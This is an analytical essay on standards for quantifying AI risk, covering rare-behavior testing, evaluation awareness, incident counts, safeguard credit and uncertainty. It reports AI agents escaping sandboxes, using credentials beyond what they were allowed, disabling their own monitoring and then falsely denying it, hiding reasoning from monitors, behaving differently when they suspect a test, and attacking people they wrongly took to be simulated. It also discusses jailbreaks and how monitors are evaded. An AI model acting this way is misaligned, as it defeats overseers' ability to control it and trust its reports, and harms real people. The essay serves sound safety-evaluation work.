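Most tests for a rare behavior find no instances of it. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.1%. At any higher rate, the test would find at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 0.1% is the 95% upper bound. When a test finds no failures, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

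| Independent trials, no failures | 95% upper bound on the rate | Events this still allows in a million similar runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A thousand events may be tolerable if each is a deleted file, but not if each is a serious breach. Ruling out a rate above one event per million runs takes three million trials. At a hypothetical $10 of computing per trial, testing one behavior of one AI model would cost $30 million.

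The trials also have to be independent. A developer might reach 3,000 trials by running 30 situations 100 times each. If the behavior depends mostly on the situation, the repeats add little information, and the bound is closer to the 9.5% in the first row than to 0.1%. A standard should therefore require developers to report the number of distinct situations as well as the number of runs.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

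An ordinary test records only whether the AI model misbehaved. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the probability that a query produces the misbehavior, called its elicitation probability. A query that looks safe after one try may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing it.

They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. In their data, −log Q(n) falls roughly as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by about the same factor. In the made-up example below, that factor is one half.

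| Number of queries | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 32% | Forecast |

The developer in this example may well see no failures in its 1,000 test queries, but the trend suggests that 100,000 queries would include one that produces the behavior about a third of the time.

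Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Underestimates are the dangerous errors. The method underestimated the risk from the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

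They also applied it to propensity. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set an AI model up for a job, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of how often a prompt would lead the AI model to choose the harmful answer were typically off by a factor of about ten, while those from the simpler model were off by a factor of more than 10,000.

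The method assumes that test queries resemble those in real use. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will often be representative, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users put AI models to new uses. They checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, and they warn that multiple-choice answers may not reflect behavior on more open-ended tasks. The method is also harder to apply to agents. Most of the experiments calculated the probability of a fixed piece of text directly from the AI model, in a single step. No single fixed text can represent an agent's misbehavior over several hours of work, so testers would have to repeat each task many times to estimate how often the agent misbehaves.

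A standard could still accept such forecasts within the range that Jones and colleagues checked, if the developer adds a margin of at least a factor of ten.

### From the test to real use

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and reported that it escaped from sandboxes less often in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Help Net Security's November 2026 article *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* gives the figures, which come from a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened.

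| AI model | Scenarios in which it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The two newer models are effectively tied. Reliably detecting a difference as small as 0.2 percentage points would take roughly 120,000 scenarios per model. The drop from 39% is far too large to be noise in any reasonably sized test, so something changed between Mythos 5 and the newer models.

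The reason for the improvement is less clear. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI had already disagreed in October about whether a similar improvement in newer models came from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. An improvement from training should mostly carry over to real use, but much of an improvement from test awareness may not.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, and that OpenAI found its agents wrote down much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

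An AI model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behavior. Anthropic tries to measure whether this awareness affects behavior, using tools that read the model's internal states. A judge then scores each test transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done. They might have been safer, more reckless or just different in style.

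Suppose a developer runs 3,000 trials without a failure, and the AI model writes that it suspects a test in 96% of them. That leaves 120 trials without stated suspicion. If those are the only ones that resemble real use, the upper bound on the failure rate is 2.5% instead of 0.1%, which allows 25,000 failures in a million runs. Even that bound may be too low, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

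Suspicion can also raise the measured rate. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran AISI's July exercise in simulation. As in the original incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. This weakens the case for discounting such failures on the theory that the model would have behaved better had it known the people were real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misbehavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

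A standard should adopt that advice and accept that it treats failures and successes differently. A failure in a test counts in full, but a success does so only if the developer can show that the model's awareness of being tested did not cause it.

### Incidents without a denominator

Evidence from real use largely avoids the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested, and a good deal of it appeared in 2026. Fortune's October 2026 article *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by October 16, most of them from May or June. A few days later, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, the company described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of those agents then falsely denied doing so.

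These cases show that such behavior happens outside tests, but calculating a rate also requires the number of opportunities. Nineteen cases in 20,000 opportunities would be a propensity of about 0.1%, while 19 in 20 million would be about 0.0001%. The count also depends on how much use is monitored and how many cases the monitors catch. If monitors covered half of all runs and caught half of the cases there, 19 known cases would imply about 76 in total. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and check, among other things, whether monitors cover all internal use and would detect an agent that had gone rogue.

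Anthropic has published more of the figures on its own incidents. Its models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during security tests because a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents. That scan had missed some transcripts with internet access, and another search found a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other incidents of similar severity.

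Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, but only because most of those transcripts offered no comparable opportunity. The right denominator for a propensity is the number of runs in which a model could have reached an outside system, so neither figure measures one. Searching the larger set is still valuable because it reduces the chance that the developer has overlooked other incidents.

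### METR's review of a claim of low risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines evidence of this kind to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning harmful aims or tendencies that the developer did not intend, is low. The report first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then makes claims about propensity, for example that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It qualifies these claims with phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" rather than rates. Its listed limitations include the possibilities that propensities change suddenly as models grow and that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

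METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, not that safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

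The review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The verdict also resembles an earlier one by METR (2026), which in May reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research and development was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence for it inadequate, and had to rely on its own tests and other outside evidence. For instance, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

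Outside METR, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a similar position in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He tentatively agrees that Mythos 5.2's misalignment risk remains low, but describes Anthropic's ratings as "a function of vibes".

All of these reviewers thought the answer was probably right but the reasoning was too weak. Nuclear peer reviewers could record that as a failed requirement, because they judge whether the analysis supports the result. Reviewers of an AI risk model should likewise judge separately whether the risk is low and whether the developer has shown that it is. Otherwise a weak analysis will pass while AI models are too limited to do serious damage, and nobody will have improved it by the time models are capable of such damage.

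### Narrow behaviors and strategic models

The argument for grading propensity is that narrow behaviors can be measured. For example, an agent either uses a password it was not given or does not, and testers can create thousands of situations to measure how often it does. Such rates can differ greatly between models, as with the fall from 39% to about 3%, and developers can compare them with records of real use. Nuclear analysts find pump failure rates useful even though pumps, too, behave differently in tests than in accidents.

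The case against quantifying propensity is that an AI model might behave well in order to pass. If it misbehaves only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, it will pass 3,000 trials or three million. The upper bound on its estimated rate of misbehavior will keep shrinking while the real danger stays the same, because more trials reduce only the error due to chance. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them.

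These positions mostly concern different behaviors, so they conflict less than they seem to. Using someone else's password as a shortcut usually helps an agent complete its task, and the agent may do it whether or not anyone is watching. Trying to escape human control would make sense only if the AI model expected to get away with it. The sceptics' argument is strongest for this second kind of behavior, which accounts for most of the catastrophic scenarios.

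The argument depends on the AI model recognizing tests reliably. Mythos 5 did not, since it mistook real people for simulated ones. An AI model that makes such mistakes may eventually reveal its propensity to misbehave. But I would not want a standard to rely on those mistakes, because awareness of tests seems to be growing quickly.

For behaviors between the two extremes, the deciding question is whether the AI model misbehaves at a different rate when it recognizes that it is being tested. Developers can check this by giving it the same task with more and less obvious signs of a test, or by replaying situations from real use. If they have access to its internal states, they can also try to suppress the signals associated with being tested. A rate that hardly changes is probably good enough for a risk model. If the rate rises sharply when the AI model is less likely to recognize a test,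 the original figure reflected how it behaves when it knows it is being tested.

### When to assume a propensity of one

If a developer cannot measure an AI model's propensity to misbehave, it can assume a propensity of 1, meaning that the AI model misbehaves at every opportunity. This is certainly pessimistic enough, because a propensity, like an operator's chance of failure in a nuclear model, cannot exceed 1. The developer then has to show that the AI model would fail if it tried. METR agreed with Anthropic mainly on this basis.

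Capability tests for this purpose instruct the AI model to attempt the harmful act. AISI ran such a test with simulated sandboxes and a monitor that had access to the agent's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 凤凰网 reports, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of all runs. A developer that assumes a propensity of one, meaning that the model always attempts the act, must use the 45% figure, because the 16% figure counts refusals, which are part of the model's propensity. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

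The version below is an illustration, not existing text.

| Grade | Illustrative supporting requirement |
|---|---|
| Category I | DESCRIBE the behavior, the situation and what counts as an opportunity, and STATE an upper value for opportunities per year. ASSUME a propensity of 1. To claim that the AI model would fail, TEST it with instructions to attempt the behavior, EXCLUDE refusals from the count, and CHECK whether it may be failing on purpose. |
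| Category II | REPORT the number of distinct situations, trials and failures, with a 95% upper bound. DRAW the situations from real use where records exist. COUNT failures even if the AI model suspected a test. MEASURE how the rate changes with signs of a test, and USE the highest rate found. EXTRAPOLATE to at most 1,000 times the number of queries tested, and MULTIPLY the result by 10. DO NOT use Category II for a behavior that could cause catastrophic harm and that the AI model would have reason to hide from testers. USE Category I instead. |

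Suppose an agent has 10,000 opportunities a year to copy itself out of its developer's network (again a made-up figure). Under Category I, the developer assumes 10,000 attempts. If testers instruct the agent to try 3,000 times and it never succeeds, its success rate could still be 0.1%, which would mean ten escapes a year. The developer would then have to remove opportunities, take credit for safeguards, or make a stronger argument, for instance that the agent cannot complete one necessary step even with help.

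The drawback of this rule is that a developer that spends a year making its AI model better behaved gets no credit for it in the scenarios that matter most, and its risk estimate will keep rising as the model becomes more capable. The drafters could soften the rule once someone shows that a measured propensity predicts behavior in real use. Until then, a developer that wants a lower estimate has to limit what the AI model can access or show that its safeguards would stop an attempt to misbehave.

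## Requirements for crediting safeguards

In the ransomware example, the $34 million of added damage is what we would expect if criminals could use the AI model without restriction. In practice, developers train models to refuse harmful requests, filter requests and answers, monitor use, ban accounts and limit who can reach the most dangerous abilities. If these safeguards remove 80% of the added damage, $6.8 million a year remains, and the expected total falls from $54 million to $26.8 million. These figures are made up, but they show why developers have a strong incentive to claim as much credit as they can. Raising the credit from 80% to 90% would halve the estimate of the remaining added damage.

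A standard should let a developer claim only as much reduction in harm as tests against persistent attackers support. Developers often quote the share of harmful requests that a filter blocks instead.

### Blocked requests and stopped attackers

Suppose a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and an attacker tries 20 times. If the tries are independent, the chance that the filter blocks all of them is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the attacker gets at least one request through 64% of the time. Account bans can change this result a great deal.

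| Response to blocked requests (made-up rules) | Chance that at least one request gets through |
|---|---|
| No bans, 20 tries | 64% |
| Each block has a 20% chance of leading to a ban | 21% |
| Ban after the third block | 14% |
| Ban after the first block | 5% |
| Ban after the first block, but the attacker can open 20 accounts | 64% |

As the last row shows, a ban does little to stop an attacker who can easily open a new account. Monitoring likewise earns credit only for the actions it leads to, such as a ban, a report to the police or a repaired filter.

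A block rate can also understate the protection, because one answer is seldom enough for an attack. A criminal who needs 50 answers, at 20 tries each, has to send 1,000 requests, and many criminals would give up or get caught before then.

A safeguard's measured block rate depends on which requests the testers chose. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new filter in Anthropic's model Fable 5 blocks one bypass technique in over 99% of cases. This result is useful, but it covers only the technique that Anthropic already knew about.

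The number of blocked requests is also a poor measure of a safeguard. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. Protection could have barely changed or fallen sharply, depending on how many of the removed blocks had stopped harmful questions. Either way, a test from before the change no longer describes the product, so any credit should name the settings it applies to.

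A blocked request may still get an answer from another model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), queries on some topics go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Unless Opus 4.8 also refuses, this safeguard removes only the extra help that the more capable model would have given.

### Layers that share a weakness

Developers usually combine several layers of protection. If two filters each miss 5% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, only 0.25% of harmful requests get past both. If the filters share a weakness, so that any harmful request that gets past one also gets past the other, 5% get past both, 20 times as many.

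Nuclear analysts call this a common-cause failure, as when a flood disables all of a plant's generators. They assign such failures their own probability instead of only multiplying the individual failure rates. One simple method, the beta-factor model, assumes that in a fixed share β of each part's failures, all the parts fail together. For two filters that each miss a share q of requests, the share that both miss is βq + ((1 − β)q)².

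| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Requests that both filters miss, if each misses 5% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 0.70% |
| 50% | 2.56% |
| 100% | 5% |

Even a β of 10% nearly triples the joint miss rate. Nuclear analysts can estimate β from records of equipment failures at many plants, but AI developers have no comparable records. A β measured on ordinary requests will probably be too low, because attackers look for shared weaknesses. Two filters are especially likely to share a weakness if the developer trained them on the same examples.

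Developers can check whether two filters fail independently by sending the first filter's misses to the second. If each filter misses about 5% of harmful requests, the first would miss about 50 out of 1,000, and an independent second filter would miss two or three of those. If the second filter misses 25, the pair lets through 2.5% of the harmful requests. Attacking all the layers at once is better still, because it gives the combined rate without assuming independence.

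A weak red team is a common cause too, because it makes every layer look more effective than it is. Murray and colleagues similarly point out that poor elicitation in capability tests would lower the estimates in every risk model at once. Touzet and colleagues find that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependence between events.

### From evasion time to a risk estimate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes inability cases, which are arguments that an AI model can't do the harmful thing, from control cases, which rely on safeguards. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through a control case for a hypothetical developer. They measure a safeguard by how much extra time an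 attacker needs because of it.

Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A paid red team then tries to get them answered, and after each hour the developer records how many requests each member has fulfilled so far. Graders score every answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). When testers would have lost their accounts, the developer tells them and adds a time penalty instead of banning them, since a ban would interrupt their search. The penalty is based on a separate test of how hard it is to get a new account past the identity checks.

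The developer then estimates the yearly risk as R = aD∫p(t)f(t)dt, where a is the number of attempts, D is the damage per success, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards delay success. If an attacker makes Q requests a week and needs E(r) extra weeks to get r of them answered, the attacker needs r/Q + E(r) weeks to reach the same chance of success that would take r/Q weeks without safeguards.

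A standard should ask for separate evidence of how long attackers would persist, because the credit for safeguards depends on this just as much as on the red team's result, and a red team can't measure it. In a made-up example, an attack needs 50 answers from an AI model, which take five weeks to get without safeguards. An attacker who gets them all has a 30% chance of success, and one who stops earlier or doesn't use AI has none. The red team finds that safeguards add seven weeks. If 60% of attackers would persist for five weeks but only 10% for twelve, the safeguards reduce the risk by 83%. If 50% would persist for twelve weeks, the same delay reduces it by only 17%.

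The calculation relies on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues say that some are false but that developers can make all of them conservative. Two fit ransomware badly. The assumption that attempts are independent fails as soon as somebody publishes a bypass that everyone can use. The assumption that the number of attempts is fixed fails because, in the running example, the AI model increases both the number of groups and how often each attacks. The example case also concerns novices with less than $30,000, and a red team that outperforms novices may not outperform professional criminals.

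Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens if safeguards suddenly stop working. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit, and the developer has promised to respond within one month. A ransomware attack in the running example takes only about three and a half weeks. If the safeguards failed completely for two months of the year and removed 80% of the added damage during the other ten, $11.3 million of that damage would remain instead of $6.8 million, and the average credit would be 67%.

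They call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters. It is useful to a drafting committee mainly because it shows which numbers a developer would have to justify.

A developer would also have to defend many claims at once. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of an inability case for cyber misuse. That part argues that, within seven days, monitoring would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and the developer would take the model offline. It has seven components, all of which must hold. If they are independent, 95% confidence in that part requires about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). Barrett and colleagues expect this to be very hard to reach, and a full case has many more components.

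The same arithmetic would apply to a safeguards case, where the claims about the red team, the test requests and the developer's response must all be true. A standard should probably require a list of these claims, with the evidence for each, rather than an overall confidence figure. Reviewers could then concentrate on the weakest claims.

### Published tests of safeguards

By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks, techniques that override safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The protection added by such a rise depends on the starting time. An increase from 15 minutes to 10 hours would hardly slow a criminal group, while an increase from one week to 40 weeks would deter most such groups. Developers should therefore report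 the time as well as the ratio.

The time experts need to break safeguards can also fall again. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Protection varies across companies, according to the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, so a developer that used an industry average could easily overstate its own protection.

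Developers' own statements are harder to turn into credit. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but how reassuring this is depends on how thorough the search was. In Anthropic's August Risk Report, "likely to be mitigated" could mean a probability of 60% or 95%. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The decision suggests that Anthropic takes its tests seriously, but Amodei's statement doesn't specify how far the filters fell short.

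To take credit for access limits, a developer must make a separate estimate for each group of users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two versions. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. A developer can't apply the credit for Fable's safeguards to Mythos users, and must also allow for criminals who take over a verified account.

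### Attackers who switch to another model

A criminal blocked by one developer can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a newer Chinese model, which its developer planned to release with open weights. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. Attackers who switched to Kimi K3 would thus have lost some capability, but far from all of it.

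Suppose an open-weight model could cause half of the added $34 million by itself, and every criminal whom the safeguards stop switches to it.

| Situation (made-up figures) | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|
| No AI | $20 million |
| Open-weight model only | $37 million |
| Open-weight model, plus the new AI model with safeguards | $40.4 million |
| Open-weight model, plus the new AI model without safeguards | $54 million |

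The safeguards now remove 80% of the last $17 million, or $13.6 million, instead of the $27.2 million the developer would otherwise claim. The developer could report that its AI model adds $3.4 million in damage to a baseline that includes the open-weight model, or that damage is $20.4 million above a baseline without AI. It could not honestly report $6.8 million, because that figure would be correct only if blocked criminals went back to working without AI.

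Safeguards are still worth having because, as AISI points out, the lag gives defenders time to prepare. But the credit given to them will shrink as open-weight models improve, even if nobody defeats the safeguards.

### Stolen models

Filters, monitoring and bans work only while the developer controls access. AISI adds that people who have a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. AISI is writing about open-weight models, but the same should be true of stolen ones. Theft would therefore make nearly every layer of safeguards fail at once, which is a common-cause failure.

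If the chance of theft is 5% a year, and the ransomware groups get the stolen copy, the expected added damage is 0.95 × $6.8 million + 0.05 × $34 million, or about $8.2 million, which is a modest correction. But if the safeguards removed 99.9% of the added damage, they would leave only $34,000, while theft would contribute $1.7 million, 50 times as much. Theft therefore makes up a larger share of the remaining risk as safeguards improve. A stolen copy also stays in use after the year ends.

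Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its weights, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). A developer could also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that a stolen model would be less dangerous. AISI tested this method on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found it effective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning (further training on new data). Crediting the method as protection after a theft would therefore require a test that includes fine-tuning.

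### A sample requirement for safeguards

The version below is an illustration, not existing text.

| Grade | Illustrative supporting requirement |
|---|---|
| Category I | NAME the safeguards, their settings and the users they cover. ESTIMATE the share of attackers stopped over repeated tries, not the share of requests blocked. The figure may come from the weakest comparable product. CREDIT only the most effective layer. GIVE no credit for bans without a test of how hard it is to open a new account. ASSUME that safeguards remove nothing after theft. |
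| Category II | TEST all layers together, using people at least as skilled, equipped and motivated as the scenario's attackers. REPORT the hours they spent and the requests they fulfilled. CONVERT the added time into a risk reduction, with evidence of how long attackers persist. INCLUDE the chance of theft, the time needed to repair a bypass, and switching to other AI models. USE the same baseline as for uplift. |

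With only the 95% filter and attackers who try 20 times, a developer could claim a 36% reduction under Category I, which would leave $21.8 million. To claim 80%, it would need Category II evidence. Crediting a single layer is harsh on developers whose layers are independent, but they can prove independence by testing the layers together.

The drafters would also have to specify what the percentage applies to. Taking 80% off the added damage leaves $6.8 million. Taking 80% off the increases in groups, attempts and success separately leaves about $5.2 million, because the three reductions multiply. A developer should use the second calculation only if its tests measured the effect on each factor.

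## Requirements for stating uncertainty

In the ransomware example, whose numbers are all made up, an AI model without safeguards raises the expected damage from $20 million a year to $54 million, or 2.7 times. That figure is the product of three estimates: 1.2 times as many groups, 1.5 times as many attempts and a success rate 1.5 times as high. If the developer is 90% confident that each true ratio lies between half and twice its estimate, the 90% interval around 2.7 runs from about 0.8 to 9 when the three errors are unrelated, and from about 0.3 to 22 when they move together. If a standard required only an interval for each estimate, readers could not tell which of these two ranges applied.

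### Chance and lack of knowledge

Nuclear analysts separate aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. More research reduces only epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2022) credits Vesely and Rasmuson with dividing epistemic uncertainty in the 1980s into parameter uncertainty (uncertain numbers), model uncertainty (uncertain structure) and completeness uncertainty (missing scenarios).

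Chance matters much less than lack of knowledge in the ransomware example. With the AI model, criminals make 1,800 attempts a year and succeed in 3% of them, so we expect 54 successes. If those figures were exactly right, the count would still vary by chance, falling between about 42 and 66 in nine years out of ten. Lack of knowledge produces a range of $16 million to $179 million, even if the errors are unrelated. For a rare catastrophe, chance can matter more. An event with a 1 in 20 chance per year and a cost of $1 billion has an expected cost of $50 million a year, but most years cost nothing, so a few quiet years are weak evidence that the estimate was too high.

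The nuclear standard leaves the method open here too. NRC staff and contractors fill that gap in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017). Its companion is EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008). The table summarizes the expectations set out in the two guides.

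| Kind of uncertainty | Question in the ransomware example | Nuclear treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | Is the success rate with AI 3% or 6%? | A probability distribution for each important number, carried through to the total |
| Model | Do more groups take up ransomware when it pays better? | Named assumptions, and a new calculation under reasonable alternatives |
| Completeness, known gaps | What about a scenario the developer left out? | Add it, narrow the decision, or use a pessimistic estimate to show that it is small |
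| Completeness, unknown gaps | What about a scenario nobody has thought of? | Safety margins, independent layers of protection, and monitoring |

AI developers have no such guides to consult, so an AI standard would have to be more explicit than the nuclear one.

### Errors that move together

If three factors are each uncertain by a factor of 2 and their errors are independent, their product is uncertain by a factor of 2 to the power √3, or about 3.3, because an overestimate of one factor partly cancels an underestimate of another. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the product is uncertain by a factor of 2³, or 8. The table assumes that each factor is lognormally distributed, so that an estimate is as likely to be half the true value as double it, and treats the $20 million baseline as known.

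| Errors in the three factors (made-up figures) | 90% interval for uplift | Mean uplift | Mean damage per year | Chance that expected damage exceeds $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.8 to 9 | 3.5 | $70 million | 4% |
| Partly related (correlation 0.5) | 0.5 to 15 | 4.6 | $92 million | 10% |
| Moving together | 0.3 to 22 | 6.0 | $120 million | 15% |

The middle estimate is 2.7 in every row, but the mean is higher because uplift can't fall below zero and has no upper limit. Drouin and colleagues explain that many of the NRC's numerical limits apply to the mean. If the errors move together, a developer that multiplied its best guesses and compared the resulting 2.7 with such a limit would be using less than half the correct figure.

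The nuclear term for this effect is the state-of-knowledge correlation. Suppose a plant has two generators of the same type, and the analyst thinks each fails either 0.1% or 1.9% of the time, with equal probability. Both estimates come from the same records, so if the true rate is 1.9% for one generator, it is 1.9% for the other too. The average chance that both fail is therefore (0.001² + 0.019²)/2, or 1.8 in 10,000. Squaring the average rate of 1% would give only 1 in 10,000. The two results differ even if the generators fail independently, with no flood or other shared cause, because any error in the estimated rate applies to both.

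In nuclear power, this correlation usually has a modest effect. EPRI found that it raised core-damage frequency by less than 10% in several sample PRAs, because few of the important accident sequences depend on two numbers from the same data. If two such numbers are each known to within a factor of three, the total rises by less than 10% as long as the sequences that contain both make up less than about 18% of the risk. In the ransomware example, every part of the total depends on all three uncertain factors, and the correlation raises the mean by 70%. EPRI also warns that the effect can be much greater when the result is a change in risk, and uplift is a change in risk.

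Errors in the factors of an AI risk model are likely to be related because the estimates share evidence. A developer may use one benchmark score to estimate how much the AI model speeds up attacks, how often they succeed and how many new attackers it attracts. If the benchmark overstates the help that criminals get in practice, all three estimates will be too high. Weak capability tests would make all three too low, and Murray and colleagues at SaferAI expect this possibility to matter more than any other number in a large set of risk models. Errors can also be related because the same experts often estimate every factor and bring the same general outlook to each.

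Some errors may offset each other. If AI attracts more newcomers than expected, their lack of skill could lower the average success rate. The last row of the table is therefore an extreme case, and a developer should be able to argue for a less extreme one. The best argument is that the estimates rest on separate evidence. EPRI notes that the correlation weakens when owners collect separate data for different sets of pumps. A developer could likewise estimate the number of groups from incident records and the success rate from a trial.

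The low ends of the intervals deserve less attention. An uplift of 0.3 means AI cuts ransomware damage by 70%, which is hard to believe. That value appears only because the example allows for error by the same factor in both directions. A developer that rules out such a reduction should use a lopsided distribution and explain why.

### SaferAI's simulation

Analysts usually combine uncertainties by Monte Carlo simulation when there are more than a few factors. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain number, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the result is. EPRI recommends simulation even for nuclear owners who need only Category II, which in the 2009 edition requires them to "estimate" the effect of the correlation. EPRI considers the alternative, using a figure from a similar plant, more subjective and more complicated.

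In the sixth step of SaferAI's method, simulation, Murray and colleagues first turn each expert's answers into a probability distribution. For quantities such as attempts per year, they use a distribution whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are its minimum and maximum and m is the most likely value. If the minimum is 5 attempts, the maximum is 45 and the most likely value is 15, the mean is 18.3. They chose this kind of distribution partly because experts tend to report the most likely value rather than the mean. Multiplying most likely values gives a number with no clear meaning, which in the running example would be only about 1.6.

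In each round, the computer picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's curves, which keeps each expert's view intact. Suppose one expert thinks the AI model gives criminals no help, while another expects 1.4 times as many groups, twice as many attempts and twice the success rate. Averaging each factor across the two experts gives 1.2, 1.5 and 1.5, which multiply to an uplift of 2.7, a figure neither expert believes. The experts' own totals are 1 and 5.6, with a mean of 3.3.

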